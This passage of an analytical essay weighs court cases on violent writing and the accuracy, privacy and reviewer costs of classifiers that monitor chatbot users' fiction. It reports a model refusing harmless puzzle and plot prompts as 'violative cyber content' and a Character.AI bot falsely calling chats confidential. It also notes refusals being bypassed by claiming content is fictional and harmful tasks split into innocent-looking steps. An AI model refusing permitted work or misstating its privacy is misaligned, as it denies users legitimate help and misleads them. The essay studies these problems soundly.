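One of the best-documented cases dates from October 1998, a few months before Columbine. James LaVine, a high school student in Washington State, gave his English teacher a poem whose narrator shoots 28 people dead at a school. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Lavine v. Blaine School District* (2001), the school already knew that he had talked about suicide, had left home for a time after a dispute with his father, and had been in a fight at school. It also knew that his former girlfriend's mother had reported that he was stalking her daughter.

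A sheriff's deputy visited LaVine at home, and his mother said he had no access to weapons. The psychiatrist on duty that evening did not find enough grounds to conclude that he was in imminent danger of causing serious harm, but the school expelled him anyway. Another psychiatrist met him three times and recommended that he return, but also thought the school had been right to remove him at first. LaVine missed 17 days and finished the year without incident.

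The federal appeals court called it a close case but upheld the expulsion, because the poem and the facts about LaVine's life together gave the school reason for concern. The court also ruled that the school could not keep a record of the expulsion in his file once the school had decided he posed no threat, as the Student Press Law Center's *Poem by Washington state student about school shooting is grounds for expulsion* (2001) reports. When the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, a dissenting judge objected that schools could now punish writing that threatened nobody if they thought it showed that its author was disturbed and therefore dangerous.

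A provider's reviewer would be in a worse position to judge the risk than the school was. The school based its decision largely on what staff knew about the boy, while the reviewer might have only the poem and perhaps some earlier chats.

In 2001, a 15-year-old in California known as George T. showed classmates a poem with the line "I can be the next kid to bring guns to kill students". A juvenile court ordered 100 days' detention for making criminal threats. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2004 (*In re George T.*), reasoning that the poem described what its narrator could do, not what he would do. George had no history of conflict with the girls who read the poem, and he had made no threatening gesture. However, police found a handgun and a rifle in his uncle's house, where he was living, and George had known there were guns there.

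The California court declined to presume that poems are not threats, since a writer can announce a murder as plainly in rhyme as in prose. It also thought the school was "amply justified" in acting on a frightened classmate's report, and noted that the two Columbine killers had written extremely violent poems for their English classes. Its ruling therefore supports checking on a writer who causes concern without assuming that the writer has committed a crime.

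Graphic content is a poor guide to how threatening a text is. *Court Distinguishes Between Threats, Free Speech* (Walsh, 2001) describes two Wisconsin rulings from the same day. The court ruled that a student's essay about beheading his teacher with a machete was protected speech, but that another student's statement that he planned to "do something similar" to Columbine was an illegal threat. The essay was far more vivid than the statement but did not announce a plan.

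Schools have had more freedom to discipline students than prosecutors have had to charge them. The Student Press Law Center's *Court rules against student who wrote violent dream story* (2007) reports that an appeals court upheld the suspension of a Georgia girl who had written in a notebook about shooting a teacher in a dream. According to Education Week (2007), the court thought it "imperative" that school officials have discretion in such cases. *Justices Decline Case on Student’s Violent Writing* (Trotter, 2007) describes the suspension of a ten-year-old who read classmates a story in which they appeared in a killing spree. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his family's appeal.

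The grounds were firmer in an Oregon case in which a student had written a list of fellow students who "must die". According to Justia's summary of *McNeil v. Sherwood School District 88J* (2019), the court relied on the nature of the list and on two facts from outside the text, the student's access to firearms and how close he lived to the school.

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often violent writing comes before violence. They reached the courts because somebody contested a punishment, and a student who had carried out a shooting would be unlikely to sue over a suspension.

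### Kidnapping plans that were fantasy

The most detailed attempt to separate dark fantasy from a plan was a court case involving adults. Gilberto Valle, a New York City police officer, used a website called Dark Fetish Network to send strangers photographs of women he knew and discuss kidnapping, torturing, killing and eating the women. His wife found the chats, some of them about her, moved out with their baby and contacted federal authorities. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Second Circuit's *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015) upheld that decision by two votes to one. By then he had spent 20 months in pretrial detention.

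Valle exchanged messages with 24 people. Eight to ten investigators and about two prosecutors sorted the conversations and decided that 21 of the correspondents were fantasising and three were serious. The lead FBI agent said the serious chats had dates, names and activities that someone would use in a real crime, while people in the other chats had said they were fantasising.

The judges found no such difference. The chats that investigators called fantasy also contained photographs of real women, dates for kidnappings, prices, chloroform and claims of having watched the victims. One evening Valle discussed kidnapping a woman in a supposedly serious chat, and an hour later he discussed the same thing in a supposed fantasy about her.

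Several other facts persuaded the Second Circuit that the supposedly serious chats were fantasy too. Valle had agreed to kidnap one woman in Manhattan and another in Ohio on the same day he was to lure his wife to India or Pakistan. He wrote about a human-sized oven and a remote cabin, neither of which he owned. He never learned his correspondents' real names, phoned them or tried to meet them. When the dates came, nothing happened, and the conversation moved on to somebody else.

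The strongest evidence against Valle concerned Kimberly Sauer, a college friend. Valle wrote a "blueprint" for abducting her, searched online for how to kidnap someone and then had lunch with her. Judge Chester Straub, who dissented, thought a jury could reasonably see these as steps in a real plan. He also noted that Valle had told his correspondent that the kidnapping was an "absolute truth". The majority replied that Valle had brought his wife and daughter to the lunch and had bought none of the materials listed in the blueprint. Valle had also given a false surname for Sauer and avoided revealing her address.

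The majority seems to have had the stronger argument about Sauer, since someone who wants help with a kidnapping has little reason to hide where the victim lives. But the majority decided only that the evidence left reasonable doubt, not that Valle was harmless. His wife had good reason to leave and ask for an investigation.

A linked case involved a real plan. In *United States of America v. Robert Christopher Asch*, the Second Circuit upheld Asch's conviction and 15-year sentence. Asch had plotted with Richard Meltz and Michael Van Hise to kidnap members of Van Hise's family. The men used their real names, and Asch spoke to Meltz by phone. He crossed state lines to meet Van Hise, who showed him where they could leave a body. In a second plot, against a woman who was actually an undercover agent, Asch bought a stun gun and carried out surveillance.

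Van Hise was also one of Valle's three supposedly serious correspondents. The judges found no material difference between his chats with Valle and an admitted fantasy, yet a jury found that he had conspired with Asch. The Asch plot differed from the Valle chats mostly in what the men did offline.

### What a monitor could see

The features that mattered in these two cases would look different to a provider with only a chat log.

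| Feature | How the courts treated it | What a chat log could show |
|---|---|---|
| Real names and photographs | Present in Valle's fantasies as well as in Asch's plot | The name, but often not whether it belongs to a real person |
| Places | Valle hid Sauer's address, while Van Hise shared his family's location | An address, if the user types one |
| Dates | Weak evidence when they passed without action | The date, and sometimes whether the story simply continues after it |
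| Impossible plans or invented equipment | Strong signs of fantasy | Often visible |
| Research into methods | Some evidence of intent, but not enough alone | Visible if the user asks the model |
| Purchases | Strong evidence in Asch's case | Only what the user mentions |
| Meetings and surveillance | Strong evidence when clearly tied to the plan | Only what the user mentions |

The log is least reliable for the kinds of evidence the courts found strongest, such as a gun purchase or a real victim. A line like "I bought a gun" may come from the user or from a character in a thriller. To check whether a named victim exists, a reviewer would have to investigate the user's life outside the session, which would be much more intrusive than reading the story.

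Some of the courts' tests also don't apply to a private session with a model, because only one person is involved. Asch and his partners exchanged real names and arranged to meet, which a user and a chatbot cannot do. The absence of a partner isn't reassuring, though, because an attacker can act alone.

The most useful warning sign in a chat log is probably the user stepping out of the story. For example, someone writing about a stalker might ask when a particular neighbour gets home, which the plot does not explain. Another user might say, outside any scene, that they have bought a rifle and name a living target. A real name alone is much weaker evidence, since people put their bosses and former partners into stories, as Valle did with women he knew. The Tumbler Ridge case cannot show which of these signs would have worked until the full chats are public.

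### Studies that would answer the question

To find out whether writing sexual fiction about minors makes people more dangerous, researchers could follow adults who are attracted to children but have not offended. They would record the use of stories, images and dolls separately, measure attitudes and sexual satisfaction every year, and count both later offences and stated willingness to offend. If attitudes became more permissive after people took up written role-play, and offences followed, escalation from fiction to offending would look much more likely. If the permissive attitudes came first, the fiction would look more like a sign of them than a cause.

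Such a study would be difficult to run. Woodward, Lievesley and colleagues (2024), in *Sexual fulfilment, wellbeing and risk considerations*, describe how ethical and legal problems and social stigma hinder research on this group. A participant who admits to an offence may also risk arrest. A provider could supply stronger evidence about cause by introducing an output limit in randomly chosen regions first and surveying volunteers in every region. The surveys could reveal changes in attitudes, but offences would probably be too rare to compare, and some users would switch to other models. For violent fiction, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to write either violent or neutral stories over several months and measure their hostility, although greater hostility would be only weak evidence that writing such stories leads to attacks.

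Researchers could test whether fiction helps identify people who are already dangerous by comparing the chat histories of people who later committed serious violence with those of similar users who did not. They would start from known attackers because a random sample of users would contain almost none. The comparison users should be drawn at random, since people with embarrassing histories would be less likely to volunteer. Assessors who did not know which users had attacked would record violent stories, real names, purchases and remarks made outside the story.

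A monitor would have no reason to treat violent stories as a warning if attackers wrote them no more often than other users did. If attackers differed mainly in naming real targets or mentioning purchases, a monitor should look for those details rather than gore. Following up OpenAI's referrals would not answer these questions, because the referrals leave out every violent writer its systems never flagged.

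## How often monitoring gets fiction wrong

A provider that knows what to look for still has to find it among an enormous number of stories. It has to choose the classifier score at which a session is flagged. A lower threshold catches more abusive sessions but also flags more innocent ones. This trade-off is especially hard in fiction, because a forbidden story and an innocent one can share most of their words.

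### Why fiction is hard to classify

AI Dungeon's 2021 filter matched words, so it flagged a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Some providers now use language models instead. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its classifiers as Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation. A language model should be able to distinguish an object's age from a child's, but surface features can mislead it too. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared ten models as moderators of online posts. Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 30 harmless posts as sexual with one style of instructions and 176 with another style that included examples. The researchers suspect that the examples led several models to match superficial words or images. Gemini 3.5 made at most 23 false positives with any set of instructions, so a writer's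 risk of being wrongly flagged depends a good deal on which model the provider uses and how the provider words the instructions.

Characters' ages are often unclear. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI and 1,000 chosen at random. Only 23% of the popular descriptions and 16% of the random ones stated an age, yet 63% of the popular ones set up an intimate relationship with the user. One popular character is a bully at the user's high school who has to do a project with the user. The bully and the user's character could each be 15 or 18. A classifier can't treat every character as an adult, because 21% of the popular descriptions that stated an age included a character between 13 and 17. Dark themes don't help a classifier either, since 22% of the popular descriptions involved violence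 or abuse.

The evidence may also be spread over many turns. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that sexual content in chats between players of the online game often built up across messages and relied on implicit context. Role-play with a model can run much longer. A character's age, mentioned on the third turn, may determine whether a scene on the two-hundredth is forbidden. A monitor that reads one message at a time will miss this, but reading the whole conversation exposes it to more text that could trigger a false alarm.

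The model also writes much of the text, so a score for the whole session mixes what the user asked for with what the model added. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied 573,453 English conversations from the public WildChat collection. WildChat labels a conversation "toxic" if either of two automated filters flags any turn. The label covers 35% of the fiction and, by subtraction, about 7% of everything else. Many of these labels are probably correct, since 27% of the fiction was sexually explicit. Still, if a provider sent every "toxic" conversation to a reviewer, about seven in ten would be fiction.

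People also disagree about such material. When the three researchers each labelled the same 300 conversations, their agreement on which were sexually explicit was 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An OpenAI model then flagged 69% of the conversations they had settled on as explicit, and 84% of its flags were correct. These percentages are rough because the sample probably contained only about 30 explicit conversations, given that about a tenth of WildChat's conversations are explicit. Judging whether a scene glorifies abuse is also much harder than judging whether it is explicit.

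### A worked example

Suppose a provider scans 1,000,000 private sessions and the base rate, the share of sessions that are abusive, is 1 in 1,000. Then 1,000 sessions are abusive and 999,000 are innocent. If the classifier catches 95% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, it produces 950 true flags and 9,990 false ones. Even with these low error rates, only 8.7% of its flags are right.

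If b is the base rate, c the share of abusive sessions caught and f the share of innocent sessions wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

When b is very small, the false flags outnumber the true ones even if f is small too.

Suppose that human reviewers uphold 90% of the true flags and clear 95% of the false ones. That leaves 855 true flags and about 500 false ones, so 63% of the resulting sanctions are correct. This is far better than banning people automatically, but about 500 innocent sessions still lead to sanctions, 145 abusive sessions go unsanctioned, and the reviewers have to read 9,990 innocent sessions.

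The answer depends heavily on the base rate.

| Abusive sessions | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Sanctions that are right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 15% |

Reviewers read about the same number of innocent sessions in every row, because that number depends almost entirely on the classifier's false-positive rate. If the provider cut that rate from 1% to 0.1%, reviewers in the middle row would read 999 innocent sessions instead of 9,990, and nearly half the flags would be right.

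The example probably overstates how accurate reviewers are, because it assumes that they clear 95% of the false flags however misleading the stories are. A story that a good classifier wrongly flags is likely to be hard for a person to judge too, such as a survivor's detailed account of abuse. A provider that runs several classifiers also has to deal with the errors of each one. If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged a different 1% of innocent sessions, reviewers would have to look at 10% of those sessions.

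### How common abusive fiction is

There seems to be no public estimate of the base rate for any large chatbot. The nearest thing to a count comes from data exposed by accident. In March 2025 the security firm UpGuard (2025) searched the internet for badly configured servers running llama.cpp, free software for operating open models. It found about 400, of which 117 exposed what people were typing. Most of those showed only a test question or nothing, but three were running long erotic role-plays. UpGuard collected the text from the two busiest once a minute for 24 hours and obtained 952 different messages. It sorted these by their first 100 characters into 108 scenarios, five of which involved children. Some of the text described sexual activity involving fictional children aged 7 to 12.

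Five in 108 is 4.6%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of all role-play that is abusive. UpGuard chose the two servers because they were busy with erotic role-play. According to WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025), UpGuard could not identify who ran them and thought they were probably small installations, possibly belonging to individuals. The messages came without usernames, so one person could have written all five scenarios. People who want forbidden scenes also have a reason to avoid the large services and use an open model. The sample shows that some people write such role-plays, but it is weak evidence of how many do.

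It does suggest that the base rate could differ greatly between services. If 4.6% of sessions on an unrestricted erotica site were abusive, about 82% of the flags from the classifier in the worked example would be right, whereas most of its flags on a general chatbot could be wrong.

OpenAI's count of its reports to NCMEC does not separate out fiction, so it cannot show how often monitoring gets fiction wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a more useful breakdown of the 15,079 reports Anthropic made in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new abuse material. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. Nearly all the reports therefore concerned child abuse material rather than stories.

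Estimates of how much chatbot use is fiction are better, though they vary widely with the method. Gupta and colleagues classified 34% of WildChat conversations as fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. Of the people who wrote fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. WildChat was also an unusual service that offered free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, from April 2023 to May 2024. It was on a site popular with software developers, and users had to agree that their chats could be published. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some users may have come to test the models' limits with prohibited content. People who wanted privacy, however, would have stayed away.

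A few heavy users write much of the fiction, though their exact share is uncertain, and they are more likely to be falsely flagged at least once. If each session has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, someone who writes 200 stories, one per session, has an 87% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 1% for someone who writes a single story. The errors probably aren't independent, because a classifier that wrongly flags a novelist's subject once may do so in every chapter.

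### What current detectors achieve

Published tests of the latest monitors mostly concern other kinds of misuse, but they give some idea of what is technically possible. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, which resembles steering a story towards a forbidden scene in small steps. Most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of these tasks when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

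A 10% false positive rate is convenient for comparing monitors, but few providers could accept it in practice. In the worked example, it would produce 99,900 false flags, and fewer than 1 in 100 of all flags would be correct.

Many of the monitors' flags also came too early. The researchers marked the part of each transcript from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the task. The monitors' first flag fell within that part in only 14% to 50% of the split-up tasks. Nearly all the mistimed flags came before the first harmful step, often on preparatory steps. A fiction monitor that made the same error would flag a story for its premise.

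The researchers also made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused to take part. For most of the models tested, monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the versions that ended at the first harmful step. A monitor may therefore flag the session of a writer who requests a scene, gets a refusal and moves on, even though the model wrote nothing forbidden. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false positives as an ethical question.

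A monitor published in November 2026 does better on the narrower problem of detecting cyber misuse. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small program to read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They set the threshold so that the monitor would flag at most 5% of a set of harmless but difficult sessions. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

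That tenfold difference between the two false-positive rates matters for fiction because it shows that an innocent user's risk depends on how close their work comes to the forbidden subject. A children's author would be like the ordinary programmers, and a crime novelist more like the people in the difficult sessions. If a provider tested its monitor on a random sample of chats, the low average could hide a much higher false-positive rate among people who write about abuse or murder.

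In a separate test on single requests, the stricter of two thresholds reduced false flags from 5.7% to 2.0%, but it also reduced the share of harmful requests caught from 78.7% to 67.6%. Detection was weaker in longer sessions, although those sessions also differed in content.

Expecting 93.1% on fiction would be unwise. Alfano and colleagues used an AI judge to decide which passages were harmful, and excluded a passage from the scoring if the judge's lines of reasoning led to different conclusions. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removes ambiguous passages, which are the ones that most need testing in fiction. It is also easier to tell whether a command would erase somebody's database than whether a scene condemns or celebrates abuse.

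*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Palosaari Eladhari, 2026) tested current models on a range of tasks in designing interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 refused four prompts that the researchers considered harmless, with a notice labelling them "violative cyber content". Two of the prompts were for puzzles, one was for a set of rules and one was for a plot progression. The refusals persisted over several attempts. OpenAI's image generator refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

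These were limits on output, and the researchers do not report losing an account. They got past some refusals by trying again and others by saying the content was fictitious. This is reassuring for writers, but anyone with a real plan can make the same claim. Koenitz and colleagues do not report how often harmless prompts were blocked overall, so the test shows only that such mistakes still happen with recent models.

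### Authors who say they lost their accounts

A mistaken ban harms a writer more than a refused prompt does. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, seeyoshirun describes losing a paid ChatGPT account under the policy on child sexual abuse material. The writer had used the account for romance and erotica, and says that every character in a sexual scene was at least 22. OpenAI rejected the appeal 16 minutes after acknowledging it. The writer also lost a job-search history and months of research notes.

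An employee replied on the forum, asked for the case number and moved the discussion into a private support case, so the outcome is not public. If the author's description is accurate, the story contained no minors and the ban was a mistake, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the text.

In *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, another user recalls typing "movie" and the name of a man from a widely reported criminal case. ChatGPT refused to answer, and the next day OpenAI closed the account for "Child Sexualization Activity". The user says they wanted to understand the legal background. The word "movie" may have made the query look like a search for abuse footage. OpenAI rejected a brief appeal within minutes and said it would consider no more, but its support staff kept recommending another appeal.

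Other complaints suggest that text about preventing abuse might itself set off a flag, though the users are guessing at the cause. The programmer who posted *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)* suspects that the flag came from instructions for a bot meant to delete forbidden messages from a chat. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter blames the CVs of candidates for security jobs.

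A human may still have reviewed an appeal that was rejected within minutes. The reviewer could have looked only at one flagged passage, which might be enough if the passage was plainly forbidden. But 16 minutes is too short to read a long novel, or to ask its author a question and wait for a reply. For fiction, where context may decide the case, such an appeal falls short of the Santa Clara Principles, which call for a chance to submit further information.

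These posts cannot show how common wrongful bans are. Someone OpenAI banned for good reason may also claim innocence, and a novelist it banned by mistake may not want to discuss a child-abuse label on a public forum.

Anthropic's overall figures on bans and appeals are a useful start. From January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. In the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, a success rate of about 4%.

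The rise could mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes, that it had become better at correcting them, or that different people were appealing. Overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but that is not an error rate either, because most banned users did not appeal. The recent totals also include people banned for using Claude from an unsupported country, whose cases have little in common with those of banned novelists. Anthropic does not report figures for fiction separately. If it published bans, appeals and reversals for each rule, writers could at least compare appeals over sexual content with the rest.

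### A ban that OpenAI reversed

Granting more appeals would help wrongly banned writers, but it would also let some dangerous users back in. A California lawsuit alleges that OpenAI let one such user back in. Doe (2026) states in *Declaration of Jane Doe* that OpenAI closed her former boyfriend's ChatGPT account in August 2025 for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons", upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed it a day later. Freiberger adds in *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* that OpenAI apologised to the man.

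Doe alleges that he used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her friends, family and colleagues. She also says that he left threatening voicemails and sent a coded death threat, and that police arrested him in January 2026. He had sent her a screenshot showing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". On 13 April 2026, a judge issued a temporary order requiring OpenAI to suspend his access until at least 6 May, but had not ruled on whether Doe's claims were true.

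She does not describe his chats as fiction, and it is unclear whether restoring the account was a mistake at the time. The flag concerned weapons, while the later allegations concern harassment, so OpenAI could have been right that he was not planning a mass attack and still have restored a dangerous man's access. Freiberger writes that OpenAI restored the account just before the man began producing the reports, but Doe's declaration suggests that he had started earlier. Many of the alleged threats were made by phone and text message, which he could have done without ChatGPT.

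If Doe's account is right, OpenAI's later decision is harder to defend. On 13 November she told the company that he was harassing her. It replied, but she says he kept his access. Her complaint was much better evidence than a classifier's score, because it came from the person he was allegedly threatening and OpenAI could have checked it against an account it had already banned once.

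## What follows when people read flagged sessions

When abuse is rare, most flags are wrong. Having someone read each flagged session therefore prevents many mistaken bans, but it also means strangers read many innocent private stories.

### Why providers use human reviewers

Some of a classifier's mistakes, such as flagging a story that mentions an eight-year-old laptop, are obvious as soon as a person looks. Reviewers need context to judge other flags. If a story shows a teacher kissing a pupil, the reviewer may have to go back several pages to learn that the pupil is a 40-year-old at evening classes.

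Reviewers who read only flagged sessions can correct mistaken flags, but they can't catch the abusive sessions a classifier misses. To find those, a provider would have to read unflagged stories without any reason to suspect the people who wrote them.

Engineers can also use reviewers' decisions to label sessions as forbidden or innocent, then train or test the next version of the classifier on them. An improved classifier could send far fewer innocent sessions to reviewers.

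### Why training needs separate consent

When a reviewer reads a flagged story to decide on a ban, the writer at least gets a chance to be cleared. If the company then copies the story into a training set, the company and its other users benefit instead. The company also keeps the text longer and may show it to several more people, since engineers often want to know whether different labellers agree. Training on the story would need a new justification under the purpose limit in the 2013 surveillance principles.

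That justification is hard to give when less intrusive methods exist. Engineers can choose a better threshold for flagging using only the classifier's scores and the reviewers' decisions, so they can delete the stories. Training a new classifier requires text, but the text can be artificial. Akpinar and colleagues built their monitor of chatbot replies this way, partly to limit the need to label sensitive user data. For each risky behaviour, a model generated 700 single messages and 300 longer exchanges intended to provoke that behaviour.

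The researchers left out requests for creative writing, so their results do not show that the method would work for fiction. Artificial stories might be too tidy, stating ages and explaining motives that real role-play often leaves unclear. A provider could test the method on stories that users volunteer. It should ask for them separately from the terms of service, explain who will read them, and let people refuse without losing anything. Even then, a writer cannot consent for a real neighbour who appears in the story.

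### What staff saw at Meta and xAI

The best evidence of what readers see comes from people who read chats to improve a product rather than to check flags. Business Insider spoke to four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that some users talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or romantic partner and sent it selfies and explicit photos. The workers also saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies.

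Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that users had typed some of these details and Meta had placed others beside the chats. Meta could easily have left the details it added out of most tasks, because a worker can usually judge a reply without knowing who received it. Meta told Fortune that it limits the personal information contractors see, but allows them some access on projects that tailor the AI to individual users. Reports from four workers cannot show how often this happened across a service with a billion monthly users.

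Business Insider interviewed 30 current and former workers at xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok. Twelve said they had encountered sexually explicit material, some of it AI-generated CSAM. *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*, published by Storyboard18, describes a project in which staff transcribed users' explicit conversations. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that some of the audio came from people talking to the chatbot in their Teslas. Audio is harder to anonymise than text because a listener may recognise a voice.

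xAI had originally advised several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it had reversed that advice. The earlier rule shows that a company can keep its staff out of users' erotica when it wants to.

Tangermann reports in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that some of the workers felt they were "eavesdropping" and thought users "clearly didn't understand that there's people on the other end". It is unclear how much their review protected children. xAI made no reports to NCMEC for 2024, though the workers may have seen much of the material after that year.

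### When stored fantasies leak

Muah.AI was a companion site that advertised uncensored sexual chat and "absolute privacy". In September 2024 a hacker stole its database. Have I Been Pwned, a site that tells people whether their data has leaked, counts 1.9 million email addresses in its entry *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024) and describes the accompanying prompts as requests for images. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*, based on a look at the data, also describes prompts for chatbots, many of which set up role-play about child abuse. Many of the email addresses appeared to contain users' real names.

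Extortion soon followed, according to *The muah.ai data breach*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters. It cites reports that criminals contacted IT employees and demanded access to their employers' systems, which could be worth far more than a blackmail payment. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) cautions that nobody yet knew whether the extortionists were using what people had written or just the list of addresses. Either way, someone who had written only about adults could have received a threat.

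Many people will have little sympathy for some of those users. Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, was appalled in *Weekly Update 421* by the volume of requests for child abuse images and by people who defended the requests as "merely thoughts in someone's head". The breach supports child-safety groups' view that a service without filters will attract such requests. But a leak is a terrible way to find offenders, because it also exposes everyone else and gives criminals the same information as the police.

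Muah.AI's administrator said that moderators removed child-related characters from the public gallery. There is no sign that human review of private chats caused the breach. The harm came from Muah.AI storing readable text together with email addresses. A review system also needs readable text, at least until someone makes a decision, and a way to trace it to an account.

Other services have since exposed similar material. Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* lists 144,000 email addresses alongside prompts for adult images. Its *My Lovely AI Data Breach* reports that an April 2026 breach at MyLovely.ai, another "AI girlfriend" site, exposed users' prompts and links to the images they had generated. heise online's *Data leak at pornographic AI platform MyLovely.ai* reports that the breach affected about 106,300 accounts and that the data was available on a darknet forum.

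Separating chats from identities reduces the damage from a leak but does not eliminate it. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* reports that two companion apps from the Hong Kong company Imagime Interactive left more than 43 million messages and 600,000 images and videos open to anyone. The data held no names or email addresses, so blackmail would have been harder than with Muah.AI's database. But it included IP addresses and device information, and users may have typed names into their conversations.

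General chat apps carry the same risk. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a flaw in Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes messages to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The flaw let a security researcher open 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, including complete chat histories. The researcher analysed a sample of a million. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* reported that the AI service 302.ai had exposed more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Nobody had confirmed malicious access in that case.

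### What users know and would accept

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and found that 82% considered ChatGPT chats sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated email and social media posts as less sensitive. Nearly half had nonetheless discussed their health with ChatGPT, and more than a third had discussed their finances.

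People may use the tool because they find it useful and see no private alternative, so a provider can't infer from their use that they don't mind having their sessions read. On average, the participants also doubted that their conversations would stay private. But someone can have that general doubt, perhaps because they worry about hackers or advertising, without imagining that an employee might read a love scene they wrote.

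Some users have had good reason to believe their chats were private. The US Justice Department examined what Character.AI's chatbot told people who asked whether their conversations were private. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, quotes one reply in which the bot called itself "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without permission. The company's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose personal information in some circumstances. A provider that wants users to know about human review should at least prevent its model from denying that it happens.

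Tran and colleagues also collected 9,000 judgements from participants on short scenarios in which someone shared chatbot data. Participants cared more about safeguards on data handling than about how far they trusted the recipient. This suggests that users might accept some review under strict rules, and that a company's good reputation would be less persuasive. But the survey concerned chats in general, and a participant who would let a reviewer see an anonymous tax question might refuse to show the same person an erotic story.

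### What the work does to reviewers

The best-known case of harm to the people who do the reading comes from Kenya. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing firm Sama to label text for a filter that would detect toxic content. Some passages described child sexual abuse, bestiality and torture in graphic detail. Much of the text seems to have come from the internet rather than from chatbot users. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

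All four workers Time interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They could see counsellors, but said the sessions were rare and did not help. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early. Four interviews are too few to establish how common such injuries were, but the case makes it hard to assume that human review can make up for a poor classifier without harming the reviewers.

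The workers told Time they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. At 250, a worker has about two minutes for each passage, and at 70 nearly eight. Either might be enough to label a paragraph, but two minutes is too little to decide whether a long story justifies a ban. Spending two minutes on each of the classifier's 10,940 flags in the worked example would take about 365 hours, and spending twenty would take about 3,650, or roughly a year's work for two people. A provider can therefore save money by rushing, which is most likely to harm writers whose stories make sense only in context.

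Later reports suggest that companies now warn workers about the material, but a warning does not protect them from it. In a waiver obtained by Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI told its staff in 2025 that the content might be traumatising and cause psychological stress. One former worker told Business Insider that they had quit because they saw so much upsetting material. When OpenAI describes its own reviewers, it mentions their training and duty of confidentiality but not their pay, hours or access to counselling.

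Reviewers may also fear for their jobs if they speak up. In February 2026, Sama workers in Kenya told journalists that they had seen explicit footage recorded by Meta's smart glasses. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later, and Sama says this affected 1,108 workers, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing could easily discourage others from speaking up, though it does not prove that Meta was retaliating. Their silence would be bad for users too, because a reviewer is often the only person who could notice a colleague copying private stories.

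### Safeguards that would limit the reading

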